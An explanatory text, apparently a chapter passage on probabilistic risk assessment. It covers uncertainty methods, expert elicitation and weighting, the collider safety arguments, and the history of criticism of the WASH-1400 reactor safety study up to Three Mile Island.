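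The calculation can also understate the risk. If two pumps are of the same type, the analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. The computer should therefore draw one value and use it for both pumps. If the mean failure probability is 0.01 and the 95th percentile is ten times the median, drawing one shared value gives an average probability of 7 in 10,000 that both pumps fail, while drawing separate values gives 1 in 10,000. The NRC calls this link between the estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. Unlike common-cause failure, it matters even if nothing physical links the pumps.

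Running a model more times makes the arithmetic more precise, but it doesn't improve the inputs or add hazards the model leaves out, such as floods.

### When the evidence does not justify a distribution

Choosing a lognormal curve with a given median and 95th percentile also fixes the probability of every other value, including the extreme ones that strongly influence the mean. An analyst with no data and only a few vague opinions may not want to specify the distribution so exactly.

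The simplest alternative is an interval. Suppose the analyst is sure that each pump fails once in a hundred attempts but has no idea how closely the failures are linked. The probability that both fail must be between zero and 0.01, the probability that pump 1 fails. The accident frequency is then between zero and 1 in 10,000 per year. This interval is correct but too wide to be much help in deciding whether to buy a third pump.

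Probability bounds are a compromise in which the analyst draws two cumulative curves and assumes only that the correct curve lies between them. For example, the chance that the accident frequency is below 1 in 100,000 might be between 40% and 70%. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss more general theories, such as imprecise probability, which formally includes possibility theory as a special case.

Another option is to give each probability as an order-of-magnitude band, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000". Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use such bands because there is so little historical data on AI. Bands are easy to understand, but they widen quickly when combined. If a scenario has three steps and each step's probability lies in a tenfold band, the product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

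Analysts can also keep several competing models and give each a weight, as they often do for earthquakes. Suppose one model gives an accident frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 per year and has a weight of 90%, while a second gives 1 in 1,000 and has a weight of 10%. The weighted average is about 1 in 10,000, which neither model predicts. Almost all of it comes from the second model, so doubling that model's weight to 20% nearly doubles the average. The weights are subjective, as the NRC acknowledges. Jackson and colleagues list the use of multiple models among the open questions for AI.

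Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be updated with evidence, reply that a decision requires a single set of weights anyway. Suppose a €1 million device would prevent a €10 billion accident at a plant that will run for another 40 years. Ignoring interest, the device is worth buying if the accident frequency is above 2.5 in a million per year. If the analyst reports an interval from 1 to 100 in a million, the owner still has to buy the device or not, and either choice amounts to a bet on whether the frequency is above 2.5 in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues similarly about AI that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using imprecise and contested probabilities.

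Somebody has to choose the weights, and it is better to do so openly. The interval is still useful. If it lay entirely above 2.5 in a million, the owner could buy the device without choosing any weights. When it doesn't, the owner can see that the decision depends more on judgement than on data, which a single mean would not show.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Every method so far takes some argument for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

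P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and that in this case the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would hardly have changed if the report had said one in a trillion. General Electric's shutdown estimate of less than one in 400 trillion had this problem, since the company was far more likely than that to have overlooked something.

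One in a thousand may be a generous figure for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The error can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory:

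- In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew about radioactive heating.

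The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound, because there is seldom any evidence for it. Its value also depends on what counts as unsound. Under a broad definition that includes a misplaced decimal that changes the answer by 10%, unsound arguments are common but mostly harmless. Under a narrow definition that includes only errors that could hide a real danger, they are rarer but much more worrying. An analyst who combines the high error rate from the broad definition with the high danger from the narrow one will overstate the risk.

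An error could also mean that the true probability is lower than the estimate, but Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate already close to zero leaves almost no room below it. Nor do they think their argument forbids every action that can't be proved safe, such as dropping a pencil. With no plausible mechanism by which dropping it would destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Their own reasoning may be wrong too, but this makes less difference than one might expect. Even with a 90% chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the average is still about one in ten million.

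### The collider safety studies

Particle physicists faced this problem with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and then with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Critics worried that a collision might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might create a black hole, it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light.

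In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that theory makes all of these scenarios extremely unlikely. A dangerous strangelet, for example, would require four separate conditions, each of which experts considered improbable. They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, though at energies below RHIC's.

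Such evidence puts an upper bound on the risk, but the bound may not be low enough. Another group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to show that RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet over ten years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by six billion people and got up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring. Kent did not think the true risk was that high, and said it could well be zero. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and stressed that they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.

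Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the exploding-star calculation. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the bound. The survival argument also had a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Their corrected bound of less than one in a trillion per year still supported the conclusion, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

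In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. They acknowledged that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by a collider could be slow enough to stay.

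Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this by assuming that one safety argument after another was wrong. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they don't, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, with no visible effects. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. But astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old. This evidence also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, because we would still be here to notice if the white dwarfs were missing.

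The evidence from white dwarfs is a much better reply than a smaller number would have been, because it reduces P(X | not A), so even if the theory of evaporation is wrong, there is a separate reason to expect no disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but such a figure adds very little because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

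Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster if it were unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. Their judgment seems too harsh, since a disaster would require several arguments to fail together, and the white dwarf evidence serves as a backup in case the others fail.

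The extra arguments, like backup pumps, help less if they can fail for the same reason. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If a tenth of the errors would spoil both arguments, that chance rises to about one in 10,000. Kent notes that the theoretical and empirical arguments about RHIC are not fully independent, because one needs theory to work out what cosmic rays would have done. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to demonstrate a danger. Repeating a calculation is a good way to catch arithmetic errors, but a team that makes the same assumptions as the first will probably make the same mistakes.

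## Obtaining and combining expert judgement

At the invented plant, a single analyst judged that operators would fail to connect the fire engine's pump one time in ten. A more careful study would ask several people who know how such crews behave. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability judgements.

### When to ask experts

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that expert elicitation is neither a cheap nor an easy alternative to research. Morgan would use it only when the best available research leaves too much uncertainty to make a decision that cannot wait.

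Expert elicitation also requires people whose knowledge helps them predict. In the lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan points out that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast it, and that this is more likely when the outcome depends on human behaviour. Weather forecasters do well, and so do people who bet on horses. Across 19,396 observations cited in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, the bettors' implied probabilities matched the race results almost perfectly. But weather and horse races are fairly predictable, and forecasters soon learn the results, whereas an engineer who puts the chance of a meltdown at one in a million a year will probably never find out whether that was right.

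### What distorts the answers

The best-documented problem is overconfidence. If people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, about 2% of the true values should fall outside. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which the ranges were generally too narrow. Physicists have been overconfident too. For more than two decades, the error range around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include the value accepted today.

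In a PRA, narrow ranges make the risk look smaller, because they lower the mean even when the median is right.

People also tend to stick too closely to the first number they think of, which psychologists call anchoring. They also tend to overlook cases that don't come to mind easily. In one of Morgan's examples, a colleague says that the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, so that the best estimate doesn't become the anchor.

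Experts need to state probabilities as numbers because they interpret words differently. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency translated "likely" into probabilities, the lowest probability they thought the word could cover varied by four orders of magnitude between members. Experts can also interpret numerical questions differently. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts said afterwards that misunderstood questions might have affected the results. They also wanted an "I don't know" option, which the questionnaire lacked.

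Finally, experts who trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all n members of a panel are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ρ at 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two. As with the third backup pump, adding another expert of the same kind achieves little.

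### Running an elicitation

Most formal procedures for obtaining expert judgement follow similar steps. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) sets out one that draws on the expert panels of the NUREG-1150 reactor study.

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that everyone reads it the same way. "How reliable is the fire engine?" is too vague. "If both backup pumps fail at night, what is the probability that the crew on duty does not have water flowing from the fire engine within two hours?" is much better, though it should also say whether the crew has practised.

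The next step is to choose the experts. Morgan wants the panel to include every major school of thought rather than be a statistical sample of the profession. Budnitz and colleagues advise agreeing in advance on grounds for dropping a member, such as failing to prepare or acting as an advocate for one theory. The experts then practise giving probabilities, ideally on questions with known answers, so they can see how often the true value falls outside their ranges.

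Each expert makes a first estimate in private and gives reasons for it. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can mention a study that seems to contradict the expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often they know and distrust it, for example because of how the researchers calibrated an instrument.

Then the experts compare their reasoning. If one says 5% and another 50%, the first may have assumed a trained crew and the second not. The analyst can ask about the two cases separately, which may resolve the disagreement. Any disagreement that remains is about how crews behave. The experts then estimate again, and the analyst combines their answers and records the reasons. This takes time, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also allows lighter versions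 for less important questions.

### Delphi, IDEA, Sheffield and the classical model

The main methods differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in who or what settles the final answer.

| Method | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, through an organiser, over several rounds | Usually the median or average of the last round |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Open discussion between two private estimates | Usually the average of the second estimates |
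| Sheffield method | Discussion led by a facilitator, after private estimates | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | Not essential | An average weighted by scores on test questions |

Delphi, one of the first formal methods, keeps prominent experts from dominating the others. But participants who see only a summary of the group's answers may move their estimates towards the middle without having learned anything. IDEA lets participants question each other and then estimate again in private, so nobody has to back down in public. Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for their AI risk models.

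In the Sheffield method, a facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can agree on an answer without giving up their own opinions. The result depends a good deal on the facilitator, and a persuasive speaker can still sway the group.

Group discussion can make experts less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports this effect among specialists on New Zealand's coastal bays. It is an improvement if the experts started out overconfident. There is generally little evidence for preferring one elicitation procedure to another. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options, ran controlled experiments, and found a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of method.

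### How Cooke's model scores experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do better on a test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of this method, including guiding decisions from 1995 to 2018 during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

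Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, and the true values fall as follows:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Half of the answers surprised B, when only one in ten should have. To turn this into a score, let sᵢ be the share of true values in interval i and N the number of questions. Then

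D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2ND)

where χ² has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and an empty interval adds nothing to D. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For A, D is 0.075 and the score is 0.68. For B, D is 0.531 and the score is 0.014.

Calibration isn't enough, because an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. If rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i takes up,

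information score = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. (This version measures the expert against a flat distribution; analysts use a logarithmic scale for quantities that span orders of magnitude.) Suppose the plausible range is always 0 to 100, and that A typically answers 20, 50 and 80 while B answers 45, 50 and 55. The information scores are 0.23 for A and 1.76 for B.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is about 0.155 for A and 0.025 for B, so A gets 86% of the weight and B gets 14%. B's ranges are a sixth as wide as A's, but the true values fall outside them too often for this to compensate. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score. If it were 0.05, B would get no weight.

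Now suppose the analyst asks both experts about β, the fraction of pump failures due to shared causes. A gives a 30% chance that β is above 0.2, and B gives a 2% chance. The combined probability is 16% with equal weights and 26% with performance weights.

### Do performance weights work?

Differences in experts' scores seem to reflect more than luck. Researchers collected answers from 530 experts to 580 seed questions and randomly reshuffled the answers among the experts in each panel. If only luck separated good scores from bad ones, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. The two differed, at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion.

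The comparison with equal weights is less clear-cut. Colson and Cooke tested both methods on 33 professional studies carried out after 2006. Performance weights won in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights, but that test unfairly favours performance weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored both methods on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

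But the score on which performance weights won multiplies calibration by information. On the withheld questions, equal weights were still better calibrated, and performance weights won because their distributions were about twice as informative. That is useful to someone who wants a precise forecast, but in a PRA, where much of the mean can come from the upper tail, the better-calibrated combination may be the safer choice.

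Critics also doubt that seed questions measure the right skill. An engineer may know last year's pump failures well and still have poor judgement about a molten core. Nobody can write a seed question about an accident that has never happened, so the test has to use related subjects. This problem is worst for a new technology. Holding back some seed questions doesn't answer the objection, because the withheld questions are of the same kind.

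Ten questions is also a very small sample. Because the calibration score works like a p-value, a perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. Two such experts with equally wide ranges could get weights that differ ninefold through luck alone. The scores are much better for identifying an expert like B than for ranking good experts, so they are most useful for limiting the influence of people who do very badly.

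### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the power companies, each estimated how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Livermore study covered 69 sites.

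The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. According to a National Research Council panel, Livermore first traced the gap to three choices. The studies had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of how shaking weakens with distance, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. These choices accounted for the gap, but didn't explain why competent people with similar data had chosen so differently.

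The way each organisation consulted its experts explained much of the difference. Livermore questioned its experts one by one, with little contact between them, and combined their answers mechanically. The Institute put its earthquake specialists into teams, but its own analysts chose three models of ground shaking. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) notes that input from one Livermore expert on ground shaking could dominate the top of the range of results. That expert's model relied on data from the western United States, and reviewers doubted that it fitted eastern earthquakes. The Institute's range may have been too narrow, since three models chosen by one group of analysts probably covered too little of the disagreement.

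One expert can dominate a mean. Suppose four experts say that damaging shaking happens once in 100,000 years and a fifth says once in 1,000 years. The median is once in 100,000 years, but the mean frequency is about once in 4,800 years, roughly 21 times higher, and the fifth expert contributes 96% of it. At the sites Livermore studied, the mean was generally above the 85th percentile of the distribution. The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that its facilities should use neither study's mean curve. After Livermore corrected for how it had elicited the inputs, the gap between the two studies shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

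### Representing the informed community

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993 to reconcile the two studies. The committee decided that recommending a better procedure would be more useful, which led to the 1997 report by Budnitz and colleagues.

Geologists with incomplete data will seldom agree on one model, and pushing them to do so hides the uncertainty. The committee's main idea was to have experts agree instead on how opinion is divided, which they may well be able to do. In the committee's test workshops, experts disagreed about which model of ground shaking they would use if they could have only one, but gave very similar answers when asked to divide weights among all the models. The committee therefore decided that a study should aim to represent the range of views that the whole technical community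 would hold if everyone in it had the panel's information.

In the most elaborate version, a small team leads the discussion and takes responsibility for the combined result. The experts evaluate everybody's models, including those they dislike, and then give their own estimates with uncertainties. After that, they estimate what the informed community as a whole would say.

This gives the team a way to deal with outliers. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion one fifth of the weight. If the panel, perhaps including the outlier, agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, its weight should be one hundredth. In the example of the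 five experts, this change lowers the average from 2.1 in 10,000 a year to about 2 in 100,000.

The committee still prefers equal weights where they are justified, which requires the experts to be equally credible and either independent or equally dependent on each other. Since real independence is almost impossible, the committee shows all the experts the same data and models. This makes equal weighting fairer, but it also makes the experts' errors more alike, so the panel is equivalent to fewer independent experts.

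A more serious objection is that a weight of one hundredth reflects how rare an opinion is, and rare opinions are sometimes right. The committee's definition helps, because an outlier is someone who disagrees strongly and cannot support the view with data or reasoning that the others find solid. A lone expert with good evidence should therefore keep more weight. But if the whole profession shares a mistake, this procedure will reproduce it. The community's opinion "if fully informed" is also hypothetical, so nobody can check whether the panel described it correctly.

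The approach helps regulators because they don't have to decide which scientist is right, and one eccentric answer can no longer determine whether a plant needs strengthening. The committee's guidelines define four levels of effort, starting with a literature review by one analyst. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a project that ran from 2008 to 2011 and used the second-highest level to build a new model of earthquake sources for the region the rival studies had covered.

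### When it is better not to combine

Morgan generally prefers to show the experts' distributions side by side rather than average them. If the experts hold different theories of how something works, the average may describe a view that none of them holds. Morgan is firmest about this for nonlinear models, whose output isn't a weighted sum of the inputs. Nearly every PRA is nonlinear because it multiplies probabilities along a path.

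Suppose one expert thinks that normal cooling at the invented plant stops 0.02 times a year and that the backup then fails once in 1,000 attempts. Another thinks that cooling stops 0.002 times a year and that the backup fails once in 100. Both expect 2 accidents in 100,000 years. If the analyst averages their answers to each question and then multiplies the averages, the result is 0.011 × 0.0055, or about 6 accidents in 100,000 years, which is three times what either expert expects.

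The analyst can avoid the problem by running the whole model separately with each expert's numbers. Comparing the results also shows which disagreements matter. In this example, getting the two experts to settle their dispute about the backup would waste money unless they also settled the one about normal cooling.

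## How public criticism changed published risk studies

Outsiders may find a mistake that a whole panel of experts shares, if they can read the study and follow its calculations. They could read WASH-1400 but largely could not follow its calculations. Critics started finding errors in it in 1974, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's main result.

### The study and the meteor comparison

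In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the AEC's technical adviser, discussed a risk study with Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. According to Wellock, Hanauer was persuaded but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" That August the AEC told Congress that the study had begun and would help decide the future of the reactor insurance law. Rasmussen directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. About 60 people worked on it for three years, mostly at AEC headquarters. The AEC, which also promoted nuclear power, paid the $4 million cost.

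The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* appeared as a draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975. It puts the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. For the hundred reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year. The study team thought that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It calculated that accidents killing 1,000 or more people would happen once in a million years across all hundred reactors, the same frequency it gave for a meteor killing that many people in an American town.

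| Cause | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | Every 2 years | Every 2,000 years |
| Fire | Every 7 years | Every 200 years |
| Earthquake | Every 20 years | Every 50 years |
| Meteor | Every 100,000 years | Every million years |
| 100 reactors | Every 100,000 years | Every million years |

The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the study gives fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted for thirty years. The summary compared the 170 with the 17,000 cancers that would normally occur each year among the ten million people exposed, and concluded that the increase would be hard to detect. That was probably true, but it does not make the extra cancers less serious.

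### What the first critics found

The AEC asked other agencies, industry and environmental groups to comment on the draft, and received about 90 letters. Its own regulatory staff reviewed the study and called it a breakthrough. They thought its accident probabilities were generally too high, though the study team had not covered every type of accident.

A group of physicists convened by the American Physical Society was more critical. It objected that the estimates of deaths covered only the first 24 hours after an accident, although radioactive caesium could expose large populations long afterwards. It also doubted the methods for predicting how well emergency cooling would work. The final report did estimate cancers over the following fifty years, but its main charts still showed only early deaths. Several reviewers had asked the team to label these "early fatalities", but the team kept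 "fatalities" and added an explanation in a footnote. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), a review that the NRC later commissioned, called this an "egregious" failure to respond.

According to NRC notes of a meeting, the Environmental Protection Agency asked the NRC to keep tight control over the study's use and quickly document any misuse by the public. At a similar meeting, Interior Department officials said that the study paid too little attention to groundwater and earthquakes. Rasmussen's team had assured critics that radioactive strontium reaching a small river through groundwater would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues used the study's own numbers and found that the concentration would be about ten times the limit.

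In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, published a long critique of the study. The group's director, Daniel Ford, made the most serious accusation, alleging deliberate dishonesty. The group had found memos in which a member of the study team, E. Gilbert, described two ways to write about quality control at reactors. One was to collect only evidence that quality control worked, and the other was to examine the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert recommended the second, but the final report left out the section on quality control.

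Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge because Gilbert had recommended the honest approach and the team had also omitted much other material, but they strongly disapproved of the team for even considering Approach A. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from this part of their report. Gilbert told the reviewers that the team had been right to leave the section out, partly because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in it. That was a bad reason to omit it, because readers had no other way to check whether real plants matched the designs in the fault trees.

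### The Lewis review

After hearings in the House of Representatives in 1976, Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist who had also led the American Physical Society's group. The review group, which included past critics and past defenders of the study, worked for a year.

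They judged event trees and fault trees to be sound and an important advance, and wanted the NRC to use them more. They were also certain that the error bands were greatly understated, but could not say by how much, or even whether the probability of a melt was too high or too low. The errors they found went in both directions:

| Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Averaging method for failures with a shared cause | Too low |
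| Fires, earthquakes and accidents started by staff treated as negligible | Possibly too low |
| Extra cancers assumed not to rise with the normal cancer rate | Cancers possibly too low, by up to a factor of four |
| No credit for operators who improvise | Too high |
| Cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation | Too high |
| Arbitrary "smoothing" of the probabilities of different releases | Slightly too high |

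The averaging method drew the most criticism. To estimate the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to shut down a reactor, the team started from a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for one rod. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disables all three, which is the beta-factor model with β at 0.01, it is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

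√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. Nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and the lower bound was absurd because it ignored shared causes completely. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred a later NRC analysis based on actual experience. In 659 reactor-years, engineers had once found a shutdown system that would not have worked, at a reactor in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault would last two weeks on average, so the probability that shutdown fails when needed is

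(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 6 in 100,000

This was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. The averaging method could have caused a much larger error, and readers could not tell from the report how much error it had caused elsewhere.

Rasmussen's team made another mistake in analyzing the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which happened in March 1975, between the draft and the final report. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four pressure-relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours, when the reactor was producing less heat. To estimate how likely an earlier and more dangerous failure had been, the team assumed that the valves failed at random after an average of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% chance of failure before then. But the valves had stopped because they used up their shared supply of compressed air. Lewis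 and colleagues compared this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank. The team's model would give the car about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

Uncertainty bands that are too narrow make the mean too low, even if the median of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years is right. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is thirty times the median instead of five times, the mean rises from about one in 12,000 to about one in 2,400.

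Reviewers who worked for the power industry agreed that the error bands were too narrow but thought the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too small. It also said the results might be too low, by a factor of less than four. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television episode *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said that Rasmussen probably agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

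### Why the errors were hard to find

Much of this was hard to discover because few people could follow the report, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Lewis and colleagues often could not trace a calculation from the main text through the appendices. About thirty pages on common-cause failure appeared twice, and a third passage cited both places without noting that the text was identical. The report also did not clearly distinguish between measured probabilities, model results and opinions.

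Checking a report of this size took money and expertise, and most of the experts worked for the nuclear industry. One company told the review group that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. Rasmussen's team defended its fault trees by citing 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed rate. The team did not mention that these cases involved simple devices, such as meters and switches, in which the failure of one part determines the result. A fault tree for such a device is hard to get wrong, so the cases were poor evidence that fault trees would be accurate for a whole reactor.

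The critics were sometimes at fault too. Lewis and colleagues complained that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Bad objections obscured good ones, and some of the NRC's staff had developed what the reviewers called a "siege mentality". The staff spent years defending the control-rod calculation, although admitting the mistake would have done them little harm.

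The Executive Summary made these problems worse because it was the only part that most of the public and most policymakers read. Lewis and colleagues found that it described the report poorly and played down both the uncertainties and the delayed harm. Rasmussen's team wrote in it that society should decide what risk was acceptable, but their comparisons with meteors and car accidents strongly suggested that the risk from nuclear power was. This encouraged reviewers to argue about whether nuclear power was acceptable, which left them less time to check the calculations.

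### The NRC's retreat and Three Mile Island

When the NRC published the study in 1975, its chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also admitted that the study's peer review had been inadequate. Staff had to send the Lewis report with every future copy of the study. They could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The NRC said it still supported wider use of PRA.

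The announcement raised the question of why the NRC was licensing reactors if it did not trust its own risk estimate. Four days later Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged the other commissioners to publish a short explanation that would rely heavily on the industry's safety record. Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, made a similar case to Congress on 26 February, citing about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation. By the 3/n rule, even 440 reactor-years without a melt would be good evidence only that melts happen less often than about once every 150 reactor-years.

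On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pump failure had stopped the normal flow of water to the steam generators. A relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had not studied this plant, but they had concluded that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed substantially to the risk. Regulators had paid more attention to large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the team's finding.

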